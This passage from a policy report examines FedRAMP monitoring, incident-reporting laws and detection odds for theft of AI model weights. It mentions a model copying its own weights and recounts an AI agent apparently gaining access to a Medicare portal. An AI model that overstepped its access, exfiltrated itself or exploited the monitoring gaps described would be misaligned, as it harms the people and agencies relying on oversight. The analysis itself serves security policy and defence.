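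These ratings determine how fast the provider should act. When a Class C provider finds an exploitable weakness that is reachable from the internet, the recommended limit is two days if the provider rates it N5, four days if N4, and 48 days if N2. If the provider decides that an attacker probably couldn't exploit the N4 weakness, the limit becomes 64 days. To meet these limits, the provider only has to reduce the danger enough to lower the rating, which it may be able to do without removing the flaw.

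A provider that doesn't expect to fix or fully neutralise a weakness within 192 days must label it "accepted" and explain why. This label replaces the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which FedRAMP argued providers mostly used to accept weaknesses for long periods. The label describes the situation more accurately than a deadline that is repeatedly postponed, but the provider no longer promises to fix the weakness by a particular date. Agencies can still keep their own plans of action.

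A list of a cloud service's accepted weaknesses is worth stealing for a foreign state that wants to break into the service. FedRAMP tells providers not to share details that would probably lead to an attack, but still requires them to give agencies enough information to judge the risk. Information that makes a report more useful to an agency may also help an intruder in that agency's network.

### Monthly and quarterly reports

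Every month, providers must send agencies and FedRAMP a readable report of the weaknesses they have found and what they have done about them. Providers in Classes B to D should also make this history available as structured data that an agency's software can collect. They should update the data every month in Class B, every 14 days in Class C and every seven days in Class D.

The quarterly Ongoing Certification Report is broader. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires it to cover recent and planned changes, accepted weaknesses and any reportable incidents (or a statement that there were none). Class C and D providers must also hold a quarterly meeting where agencies can ask questions. Class B providers should hold one, and Class A providers may.

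Agencies must read the quarterly reports, but FedRAMP only advises them to review the monthly ones. It recommends that most agencies look only at overdue and accepted weaknesses rated above N2. This is probably realistic, since an agency may use dozens of cloud services, but it means that agencies will rarely check a weakness the provider has rated N2.

FedRAMP's messages to providers have also gone unread. In 2025 it tried to contact them about an emergency directive from CISA, but FedRAMP (2026) later acknowledged that its messages "systematically failed to reach" them because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now tests the inboxes every quarter, which is one of the few ways it gathers evidence about providers itself.

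### Three classes of significant change

The 2026 rules largely replace change requests with notices. The provider decides which class a significant change belongs to, and FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out what follows:

- **Routine recurring changes** need no notice. Examples include ordinary patches and updates to firewall rules.
- **Adaptive changes** are less regular but shouldn't add serious new risks. The provider must notify agencies and FedRAMP within ten business days of finishing. One example is adding a model to an AI service that already has approval, as long as no customer data goes to a new service.
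- **Transformative changes** alter the risk of using the service, such as a move to another data centre. The provider must give notice at least 30 business days before starting, send final plans at least ten business days before, and report again within five business days of finishing and of completing its checks.

A change that would put the service in a different certification class requires a new assessment. In an emergency, the provider can act first and send the notices afterwards.

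FedRAMP wants to let providers improve their services without waiting for permission, but *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) stresses that the process still requires strict change management. This trade-off seems reasonable for most cloud services, especially when a delay would leave a known flaw in place.

FedRAMP's change-notice rules offer less assurance about model weights. A new model could be on the servers for two weeks before the provider notifies any agency, and the provider might never send notice of a firewall change that opens a path to those servers. Providers must keep records of how they classified each change, but FedRAMP sees those records only if it asks for them.

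### Outside assessment of the validation process

A provider could meet any schedule for automated checks with a script that always returns "pass," so someone has to review the script. During the 20x pilots, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required assessors to examine whether the provider's checks were effective and complete, whether anyone could tamper with them, and whether they covered every system on the provider's list. Assessors couldn't rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that had generated it. They reported their findings without recommending for or against certification, and FedRAMP made the decision.

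FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine a provider's security measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and confirm that they match the provider's documentation. FedRAMP provides for annual independent assessments on the 20x route.

FedRAMP still uses point-in-time assessment. The assessor comes at intervals, but a finding that the automated checks work can support months of later results, while a finding that one storage system was closed on a given day is little evidence that it was closed the next day. The finding about the checks holds only until someone changes them, which the provider's engineers can do at any time. The assessor also starts from the provider's list of systems. In the earlier example of a forgotten second cluster, every automated check could have worked without ever covering the servers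 from which the intruder copied the model.

### An open storage system, step by step

Suppose a Class C provider on the 20x route stores case files for two agencies. While fixing a fault, an engineer changes a setting so that anyone on the internet can download the files, and forgets to change it back.

The provider must run an automated check of its machines at least every three days, so the check should fail by day 3. At this point only the provider can see the result. The check may not fail if an engineer left the storage system off the list, wrote the check badly or switched it off. An intruder with administrator access could do the same.

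The provider should rate the weakness within five days, by day 8. If it chooses N5, it should reduce the danger within another two days. A provider that used all the time available at each step could therefore leave the files open for ten days without missing any recommended limit. Most would presumably close the storage system within minutes of seeing the alert. The provider's security staff see the evidence at this stage and could understate the rating to gain time.

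**The report to agencies.** A Class C provider should treat an exploitable, internet-reachable weakness rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident, which has much shorter deadlines. If the provider rates the weakness lower, the two agencies may first learn of it from the next monthly report. They see the provider's summary, with the time of detection, the ratings and the outcome, but not the raw logs. The provider must assess whether anyone exploited the weakness, but the details it must report include no separate entry for the answer. A dishonest manager could also omit the episode.

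Each agency can accept the provider's explanation, ask questions or stop using the service. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the rules, required an agency to tell FedRAMP if its concerns were serious enough that it might stop using the service. But an overworked official could fail to read the report.

FedRAMP can demand more detail and impose a corrective action plan. Its public marketplace has displayed these plans since July. A provider risks losing its certificate if it fails to run the checks, fails to report, or rates weaknesses recklessly or deceptively, but one open storage system wouldn't normally be enough. Unless FedRAMP investigates, it sees much the same evidence as the agencies, so its decision depends on the provider's honesty or on somebody else finding the problem.

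The assessor may discover at the next annual assessment that the check was missing or broken, but could also overlook this or be lenient with a paying client. The consultancy Elevate Consult writes in *FedRAMP 20x Assessment* that the provider alone remains responsible for the accuracy of the evidence. A false report could presumably also lead to a False Claims Act case, as a false affirmation can under CMMC.

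### What automated checks miss

The payment card industry has relied on automated scans for much longer than FedRAMP has relied on persistent validation. Its security standard requires many online shops to have an approved company scan their websites every quarter. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how well these scans work. They built BuggyCart, an online shop in which they could switch 35 vulnerabilities related to the standard on or off, and ran six commercial scanners on it.

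None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and scanners certified versions of the shop that still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers also wrote a simple scanner, ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

The BuggyCart result is more relevant because the researchers knew exactly which flaws were present. The survey can't show how many real shops had passed a scan with those flaws, since some flaws may have appeared afterwards. Card scanners examine a website from outside, whereas a cloud provider's checks can read settings from inside, so FedRAMP's checks should miss less. But the study shows that a regime with regular scans, approved scanning companies and written guidelines can still certify an insecure system. Scanning companies have an incentive to be lenient because they compete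 for customers who want to pass. A FedRAMP provider's incentive is even more direct because it writes many of its own checks.

FedRAMP's rules partly address this. FedRAMP expects providers to use other techniques besides scans, and penetration testers and bug hunters can find problems that nobody thought to write a check for. Outside assessors examine the checks themselves. FedRAMP also discourages providers from setting up a separate compliance team to produce reports, unless that team takes its data directly from the people who run the service.

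FedRAMP's answer to the danger that providers will underrate their weaknesses is that careless providers are more likely to suffer a breach, and that reckless or deliberate misrating will count against their certification. This works only if somebody notices the breach, so FedRAMP would have no evidence of carelessness if a state copied files and left undetected.

*FedRAMP NTC-0014*, by the assessment firm Coalfire, reports a related concern among critics that providers could rush to meet the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure. Coalfire has a commercial interest in how FedRAMP uses assessors, but the concern is plausible because it is easier to measure whether a provider passes a check than whether it can keep out an attacker.

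Most of the evidence that agencies receive comes from posture monitoring, which checks for open ports, missing patches and wrong settings. An intruder who logs in with an administrator's stolen password may change none of these, so every check can still pass. Providers must also run intrusion detection, but agencies mostly see its results through incident reports and the quarterly statement that no reportable incident occurred.

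### Results so far

The pilots showed that companies can obtain certification this way. By July 2025, FedRAMP had received about a dozen formal submissions, and that month it announced the first four 20x authorisations, all at the Low level (FedRAMP, 2025). A second pilot covered the Moderate level. Secureframe, one of the participants, reported that 14 organisations were selected. FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under 20x in November 2026.

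FedRAMP doesn't appear to have published figures on how many weaknesses persistent validation found in the pilots, how quickly providers fixed them or what the checks missed. There also seems to be no comparison of breaches at 20x and Rev5 providers, though one would mean little yet because there are so few 20x services. The pilot participants weren't typical. Vanta, which was in the first group, and Secureframe both sell software that automates compliance, so they had unusual expertise and a reason to want the pilots to succeed.

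The Pentagon is taking a similar approach to its own systems. In September 2025 it announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace static checklists and periodic approvals with automation and continuous monitoring. The construct applies to the department's systems, so it doesn't add monitoring of contractors between their CMMC assessments.

### Whose losses the ratings measure

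FedRAMP bases its ratings on harm to government customers. An incident is reportable if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If an intruder stole the weights of a model that agencies use but didn't touch the agencies' data, the theft might not be reportable. A weakness that exposed only the weights could also get a low rating, because the agencies' work might continue as before.

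AI companies are already entering the programme. FedRAMP added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its list of prioritised AI services in September 2025. To protect weights through Ongoing Certification, a government would need to add weight theft as a separate harm and give it the highest rating.

It would also need more frequent checks. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy two terabytes in under five hours, so a check every three days could easily find the open storage system only after the model had been stolen.

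## What incident reporting can and cannot reveal

Under both CMMC and FedRAMP, the government relies on incident reports to learn what has gone wrong between outside assessments. An incident report can reveal that an attacker got in, which an assessment of controls usually can't. But the victim writes the report and can include only what it has noticed.

### From theft to response

Several things have to happen before an overseer can act on a theft of model weights:

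1. An intruder or insider copies the weights.
2. The developer detects the theft.
3. The developer decides that it has to report it.
4. The developer notifies the overseer.
5. The overseer responds, for example by examining the developer's servers or warning other companies.

Suppose an intruder copies a model on 1 March. On 9 June, 100 days later, an analyst notices strange traffic in an old log. The developer's engineers and lawyers take another ten days to decide that this was a reportable theft. If the law allows 15 days from that decision, the overseer may not hear until 4 July, 125 days after the theft. A 72-hour deadline would reduce this to 113 days, and a 15-minute deadline would reduce it to 110, only 12% less than under the 15-day deadline.

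It also matters when the 72 hours start. If they ran from the moment the analyst noticed the traffic, the developer would have to report by 12 June, while it was still investigating. Neither starting point would require a report during the first 100 days.

Promptly reporting a theft can't bring the weights back, but it lets a government warn other developers that use the same software and look for the same attacker in their networks.

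### The Pentagon's 72-hour rule

*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a standard contract clause usually cited as DFARS 252.204-7012, requires defence contractors to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. The duty applies if the incident affects a system that holds covered defence information (broadly, defence-related CUI), the information itself, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical.

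The contractor doesn't have to show that the attacker took anything. An incident includes actions with a "potentially adverse effect" on a system, and a compromise includes a breach of security policy in which someone may have copied information to unauthorised media.

The report also gives the department more access than an annual affirmation does. The contractor must identify the computers, accounts and data the attacker reached, and send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center. The contractor must keep copies of the affected systems, and any relevant recordings of network traffic, for at least 90 days after reporting. If the department asks, it must provide the equipment and information needed for a forensic analysis.

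Whether an AI developer would have to report stolen weights under this clause depends on what it built the model for and where it keeps the weights. The weights of a model built for a Pentagon contract might themselves be covered defence information. If a commercial model's weights are on the same system as defence information, the developer must report an intrusion into that system whatever the intruder took. But a developer that keeps its defence information on a separate network would not have to report a theft from its research servers under the clause.

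The definition of an incident also covers only actions "taken through the use of computer networks". If an employee plugged a drive into a covered server, copied the weights and walked out with them, the theft might not count as an incident.

### FedRAMP's 15 minutes to one business day

FedRAMP used to require providers to report any security incident within one hour. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the 2026 rules replace this with deadlines that depend on the provider's class and the severity of the incident. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* gives these limits for the initial report:

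| Effect on agencies | Classes A and B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 to N5 (disruptive or worse) | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| N2 (narrow) | 1 business day | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| N1 (minimal) | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 hour |

For Class A, the limits are only recommendations. A provider that doesn't promptly estimate the severity must treat the incident as N5, so it can't gain time by leaving the rating blank.

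Most of the new reporting deadlines are longer than the old one. Only incidents rated N3 or above at Class D providers must be reported sooner than before. As of December 2026, the rules bind only providers that obtained a 20x certification after the rules took effect in July. Other providers must follow them from 1 January 2027, when a grace period begins for existing providers. All Class D providers still use Rev5, so none has to meet the 15-minute deadline yet unless it chose to adopt the rules early.

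The clock starts after the provider has evaluated the incident and found it reportable. The provider must evaluate it "promptly", but the rule doesn't set a number of hours. In the example above, a provider could spend the ten days between 9 and 19 June deciding, and then report within 15 minutes, though FedRAMP could still object that ten days wasn't prompt. The initial report should state when the incident started, when the provider detected it and when it finished the evaluation, so an overseer can work out how long each stage took if the provider reports the times honestly.

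The trigger for reporting is an actual or likely effect on federal customer data. The old trigger also covered a "potential" loss, so the provider now has more room to decide that it needn't report.

The theft of a developer's own weights doesn't normally meet this test, because copying the weights neither discloses nor alters an agency's files. The theft could be reportable in two situations. An agency might have had the model trained further on its own records, in which case the new weights could reveal some of those records. Or the intruder might have reached the weights through servers that also handle agencies' questions and documents, in which case the intruder could probably read those too.

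Even then, the theft of a frontier model that also exposed a few harmless queries could be rated N1. If the intruder took the weights from a research cluster outside the certified service, FedRAMP's rules probably wouldn't require a report.

### Stolen weights in the AI laws

The two main American laws about AI developers leave most of this gap open. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems) counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

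If a state stole a model and ran it in secret, the theft wouldn't meet that condition. Even if somebody later got hurt, the developer would have to hear about the injury, realise that a copy of its model was involved and trace that copy to the theft. The report might come years late, if at all.

Other parts of SB 53 don't help much. A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, however dangerous the stolen model is. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is also reportable, and can include property damage of more than $1 billion. Weights might be worth that much, but the damage has to arise from something the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so a human thief copying the files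 does not count. A model that copied its own weights out of the data centre might qualify, if a court accepted that the developer had lost property when it still had the original.

Amendments to SB 53 added the injury condition, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York's RAISE Act changed similarly. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier text that listed unauthorised access to weights among the events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, without requiring any actual harm. The amended version in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's wording, including "death or bodily injury", and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

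New York's deadline is stricter, at 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, whichever comes first. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision, as it might under FedRAMP's rules. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can share them with other agencies, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office may also consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could perhaps require reports of weight theft without passing another law.

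There are reasons to limit what developers must report. "Unauthorised access" could include an employee who briefly had the wrong permissions, and a state office that received hundreds of such reports might miss the important one. The reports would also be worth stealing, like FedRAMP providers' lists of accepted weaknesses. A law could exclude trivial cases by requiring reports only when a usable copy of the weights had probably left the developer's control. Requiring reports only after an injury would also exclude nearly all the serious cases.

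The European Union comes closest to making theft reportable in itself. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable ones. A developer that signs the Code commits to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. These breaches include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the Code defines as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The developer must also report a breach that it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood". Reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

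The wording still leaves room for argument. The Code's duty concerns "serious incidents", and the Code gives priority to the definitions in the EU's AI Act, which defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure. A developer reluctant to report a theft could argue that it doesn't count without such consequences. This seems a poor reading, since the Code names exfiltration and sets a separate deadline for it. The Code also refers to an unauthorised actor, whereas the American laws refer to unauthorised acts. An engineer who is allowed to read the weights and takes them home is arguably still an authorised actor, even though taking them was not allowed.

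Signing the Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, explains that developers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement powers begin.

| Regime | Must the developer report copied weights if no further harm follows? | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
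|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon clause | Only if the theft affects covered systems, information or critical support | 72 hours from discovery | Department of Defense | In force |
| FedRAMP | Only if the theft affects federal customer data or is likely to | 15 minutes to 1 business day after evaluation | FedRAMP and affected agencies | Binding on new 20x providers |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days from discovery | California Office of Emergency Services | In force |
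| RAISE Act | No | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code | Yes, on the most natural reading | 5 days from awareness | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Voluntary |

An American developer could therefore discover that a foreign state had copied its best model and have no duty under any of the four American regimes to report it. If the developer had signed the EU Code, it would have to tell officials in Brussels within five days. Other laws or private contracts might also require it to report the theft, and many developers would presumably call the FBI anyway.

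### Who noticed the theft of officials' email

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, read email in Microsoft's cloud belonging to senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a body of government and private experts, examined major cyber incidents for the US government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is an unusually detailed public account of how such an intrusion was discovered.

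The State Department's security staff noticed the intrusion. On 15 June they saw anomalies in access to the department's mail systems, and on 16 June an alert they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert used MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence, which the department happened to have. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

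By then the group had been stealing emails for weeks. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks in all, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft took another ten days to discover that the attackers were creating their own login tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key, which the company had planned to retire in 2021. It eventually identified 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people.

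Microsoft's cloud email had FedRAMP authorisation at the time, but the duty to report incidents within an hour had no effect while Microsoft was unaware of the intrusion. The Board also found that other large cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked. It recommended that providers include basic audit logs at no extra charge, and that the government set up special reviews of certified services after particularly serious incidents.

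This single case shows that a provider with enormous resources and a valid certificate can miss an intrusion that a customer finds with one well-chosen alert, but it can't show how often certified providers miss intrusions.

An AI developer's customers couldn't detect the theft of model weights in the same way. The State Department was monitoring its own mailboxes and could recognise unusual access to them. A company that uses an AI model has no log of who reads the weights, because they belong to the developer and are on its servers. Unless an outside party receives the developer's access logs, only the developer could notice a theft.

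The stolen signing key is an even closer comparison because, like model weights, it was a secret that its owner kept and a thief could copy without removing the original. Microsoft did not detect the copying. It learned of the theft because the attackers used the key on Microsoft's own systems, where a customer saw the effects. When the Board finished its report in March 2024, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how or when the attackers had obtained the key. A state that stole model weights could run them entirely on its own computers, so even that late evidence of the theft might never appear.

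Microsoft's public account was also unreliable for a time. In September 2023 the company said publicly that it had probably found the root cause. It admitted to the Board in November that this was inaccurate, but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. An overseer that accepted the first account without checking it would have had the wrong explanation for six months.

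### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

In a more recent case, an AI agent run by OpenAI gained access on 18 June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government on 10 September. The incident did not involve theft of model weights.

The total delay was 84 days. Detection took 44 to 74 of them, depending on which day in August OpenAI made the discovery, and notifying the government took the remaining 10 to 40. A deadline of five days after discovery would have shortened the second delay by 5 to 35 days. With a 15-minute deadline, the government would still have been uninformed for more than six weeks.

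The delay in detection is the more worrying part for weight security, because OpenAI was running the agent itself and could record what it did, whereas a state that steals weights chooses its own route and can try to erase the traces.

### The incentive not to look

In all five regimes, reporting duties depend on what the organisation discovers, knows or suspects. A developer that improves its detection will find and have to report more incidents, while one that looks less carefully can truthfully say it has nothing to report. Detection also takes staff time even when nothing is wrong, because someone has to investigate false alarms. The staff who classify ambiguous alerts work for the company that would suffer from a report.

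FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) acknowledged that most cloud providers were not properly following the programme's old incident procedures, so FedRAMP could not take a lack of reports as a sign of safety. This doesn't prove that providers were hiding anything. Some may have misunderstood a rule that set the same one-hour deadline for trivial and serious events. If so, the new tiers might improve compliance.

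Developers also have reasons to look for thefts. They want to keep their most valuable property from competitors, and a theft that becomes public later may do more damage to their reputation than one they disclosed. But they have less to gain from discovering a theft once it is too late to stop it, and reporting it may bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

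The fines for failing to report are small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mondaq reported that an earlier text allowed $10 million for a first violation. Both laws fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a developer expects a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $100,000. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither law sets a fine for them.

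Higher fines for failing to report would help with thefts that a developer has detected and would prefer to keep quiet. But they could make undetected theft more common by giving developers another reason not to look for it. A regime would also need to penalise inadequate detection, which means setting requirements for logs and monitoring that an outsider can check.

Whistleblowers make a concealed theft more likely to come out. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, the law defines such incidents more widely and includes thefts of weights that cause property loss, so it should cover staff who guard weights. But the wider definition only determines which employees are eligible for protection. To be protected, they must still reasonably believe that the information they disclose reveals a serious danger to the public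 from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules.

An employee who knows about a silent theft may be able to use the second ground. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. If the theft succeeded because the developer ignored its framework, or if the developer later made a false statement about following it, that would be a violation. If the developer followed the framework and lost the weights anyway, the employee would have to rely on the danger to the public.

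SB 53's whistleblower protection is fairly strong. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 offers no reward. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The EU Code lists a policy of not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. These measures can help reveal a theft only if someone inside the company has noticed it.

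### Keeping logs and protecting those who report

Investigators need records from before an incident was discovered. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the Commission's concern that information about the lead-up to an incident is easily lost or overwritten before the developer learns of it. The Pentagon's 90-day preservation rule starts when the contractor reports an incident, so it covers only records that still exist then. If a developer deletes access logs after 30 days and discovers a theft after 100, the entries from the day of the theft were deleted 70 days before the discovery.

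The EU Code requires signatories to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but this too is mainly a record of incidents they have already identified. A more useful rule for model weights would be to keep every access record for several years, on a system that the administrators of the weight servers can't edit. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model. The records would let someone who later suspected a theft find out what had happened, although keeping them wouldn't by itself detect the theft.

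Legal protection for those who report, often called a safe harbour, can make honest reporting less risky. According to act legal, the Commission holds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, officials similarly must not treat a report by itself as proof of inadequate security. Both American AI laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, which should also make developers more willing to file them. The public will see only anonymised summaries, although there are so few frontier developers that readers may easily guess which one a summary describes.

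These protections cover the report but not necessarily what investigators find afterwards. A defence contractor that reports an intrusion may have to let the department examine its systems, which could reveal that its last affirmation was false. A complete amnesty would remove this deterrent to reporting but would also excuse companies that had neglected their security for years. A reasonable compromise might be to reduce penalties for companies that report quickly and preserve the evidence, and keep full penalties for those that conceal what they know.

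FedRAMP can act even when a provider reports nothing. Its rules require it to review periodically how providers handle incidents, and a "lack of reporting" can be grounds for a review. If FedRAMP finds that a provider lacks proper procedures, the provider has three months to fix the problem before it may lose its certification. An overseer of AI developers could also require regular reports of failed attempts to access the weights. A developer that state attackers are likely to target should see some of these attempts if its monitoring works, so reporting none for a year would be a good reason to inspect the developer.

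## How the timing of checks affects the chance of catching an intruder

In the earlier example of a stolen model, 100 days passed before an analyst noticed the theft, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that delay. How long an intruder goes unnoticed depends on how often checks are made and how likely each check is to detect the intruder. A simple mathematical model with these two quantities is enough to compare rare, thorough inspections with frequent, shallow monitoring.

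### A model of detection time

Suppose a check takes place every T days and has a probability p of revealing an intruder who is present at the time. An intruder who enters at a random moment waits T/2 days on average for the first check. Finding the intruder takes 1/p checks on average, so another 1/p − 1 checks follow the first, at intervals of T days. If the intruder stays until discovered, the expected time to discovery is

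T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

If assessments took place every three years (T = 1,095 days) and never missed an intruder (p = 1), they would catch one an average of about 548 days, or 18 months, after the break-in. If each assessment missed half of the intruders present (p = 0.5), the average would rise to four and a half years.

A thief may not need to stay that long. If the intruder stays for D days, and D is shorter than T, at most one check can fall within the stay. The chance that one does is D/T, so the chance of discovery is pD/T. For a stay of 30 days and a perfect assessment every three years, the chance is 30/1,095, or 2.7%. A real assessment would be less likely to find the intruder. CMMC Level 2 assessors don't search for intruders, and if they happened to notice one in ten of those present, the chance would be 0.27%.

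With daily monitoring, 30 checks fall within the same stay. The intruder escapes only if all 30 fail, so the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − p)^30. If each daily check has a 5% chance of revealing the intruder, the chance over the whole stay is 79%. A skilled attacker might reduce the daily chance to 0.1%, which would lower the chance over the whole stay to 3%.

The table adds a search for hidden intruders every 90 days. All the probabilities are illustrative and don't come from measurements.

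| Check | T (days) | p | Average time to discovery if the intruder stays | Chance of discovery in a 30-day stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect assessment every three years | 1,095 | 100% | 548 days | 2.7% |
| Daily monitoring, ordinary intruder | 1 | 5% | 19.5 days | 79% |
| Daily monitoring, skilled intruder | 1 | 0.1% | 999.5 days | 3% |
| Quarterly search, skilled intruder | 90 | 50% | 135 days | 17% |

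Over 30 days, daily monitoring is about as likely to catch the skilled intruder as the perfect three-yearly assessment, despite involving more than 1,000 times as many checks. When the chance of discovery is small, it is roughly pD/T, where p is the chance that a single check detects the intruder, D is how long the intruder stays and T is the time between checks. Checking ten times as often therefore raises the chance by about as much as making each check ten times as sensitive. How much frequent checks help depends on how sensitive they are to that particular attacker. The quarterly search is more likely than daily monitoring to catch this intruder because it is 500 times as sensitive, while daily monitoring is only 90 times as frequent.

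Frequent checks are much more valuable for finding broken controls than for finding intruders, because p, the chance that a single check finds the problem, can be close to 1 for a broken control. If an automated check reads a storage system's settings every three days, it should take a day and a half on average to discover that the system has been opened to the internet. The same check could run every minute and still miss an intruder who uses an administrator's password and changes no settings.

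Logs can make up for infrequent checks. If traces of an intruder survive for L days after the intruder leaves, an assessor who examines the logs has D + L days in which to find evidence of the intrusion. With 90 days of logs, the perfect three-yearly assessment would discover 11% of 30-day intrusions instead of 2.7%. With three years of logs, every intrusion would leave traces for at least one assessment, and the chance of discovery would be p. This assumes the intruder can't alter the logs and the assessor searches them properly. Even then, the discovery could come almost three years after the theft.

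### How long real intruders stay

The best-known figures on dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions. According to its *M-Trends 2026* report, the median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It had fallen from 416 days in 2011 to a low of 10 in 2023.

The overall median of 14 days combines very different attackers. When the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, typically through a ransom note, the median was seven days. Espionage cases and cases in which North Korean IT workers obtained jobs under false or stolen identities each had a median of 122 days. In *M-Trends 2026*, the announcement that accompanied Mandiant's report, Kutscher (2026) explained that criminal groups had optimised for immediate impact, while sophisticated espionage groups and insiders had optimised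 for persistence. A state that stole model weights would have no reason to send a ransom note, so the overall median is a poor guide to how quickly a developer would discover the intrusion.

Some espionage campaigns last much longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions at American law firms, software providers and technology companies by suspected China-linked groups, which remained undetected for 393 days on average. The groups used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets an intruder return. In several cases they logged in to internal code stores with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole repositories, which is similar to what a thief of model weights would do.

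Treating all the ways of discovering an intruder as one daily check puts these figures in the model's terms. A median of 14 days corresponds to a daily chance of discovery of just under 5%, close to the table's figure for the ordinary intruder. The espionage median corresponds to about 0.6% a day, or a 16% chance of discovery within 30 days. For BRICKSTORM, the daily chance is about 0.25%, or 7% within 30 days. The table's skilled intruder, at 0.1% a day, is stealthier than the average BRICKSTORM case, but not implausibly so.

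The conversion also shows that the model fits Mandiant's data poorly. If every intruder faced the same daily chance of just under 5%, only about one in 70 million would remain undiscovered after a year, but 6% of those in Mandiant's sample did. The model also predicts that 29% of intrusions would be discovered within a week, when 41.5% were. Intruders evidently differ a lot in how easy they are to find, so an average overstates the chance of catching the hardest to find, which are the ones a developer should worry about most.

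Mandiant's sample comes from targeted attacks that the company investigated between January and December 2025, and victims can only hire an investigator for an intrusion they know about or suspect. The figures therefore omit intruders who are still hidden or who left unnoticed, so the true dwell times of state attackers are probably longer. Lost logs can also make an intrusion seem to have started later than it did. But companies may handle simple cases themselves and call Mandiant for difficult ones, which would bias the sample toward longer dwell times.

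The BRICKSTORM figure should be read with even more caution because it describes a single campaign, which Google publicised partly because it was so stealthy. It is also a mean, which a few very long intrusions can pull up, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians. It shows that capable groups can stay hidden for more than a year, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### When every check misses the same thing

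The calculation for daily monitoring assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that missing an intruder today doesn't make a miss tomorrow more likely. This is often false, because an intruder in a place the monitoring doesn't cover will escape it every day.

For example, the groups installed BRICKSTORM on network appliances and virtualisation servers that can't run the usual monitoring software. Yoder and colleagues explain that companies often have poor records of these appliances, don't monitor them and leave them out of their central logs. Monitoring on ordinary computers could therefore work perfectly for a year without examining the machines where BRICKSTORM was installed.

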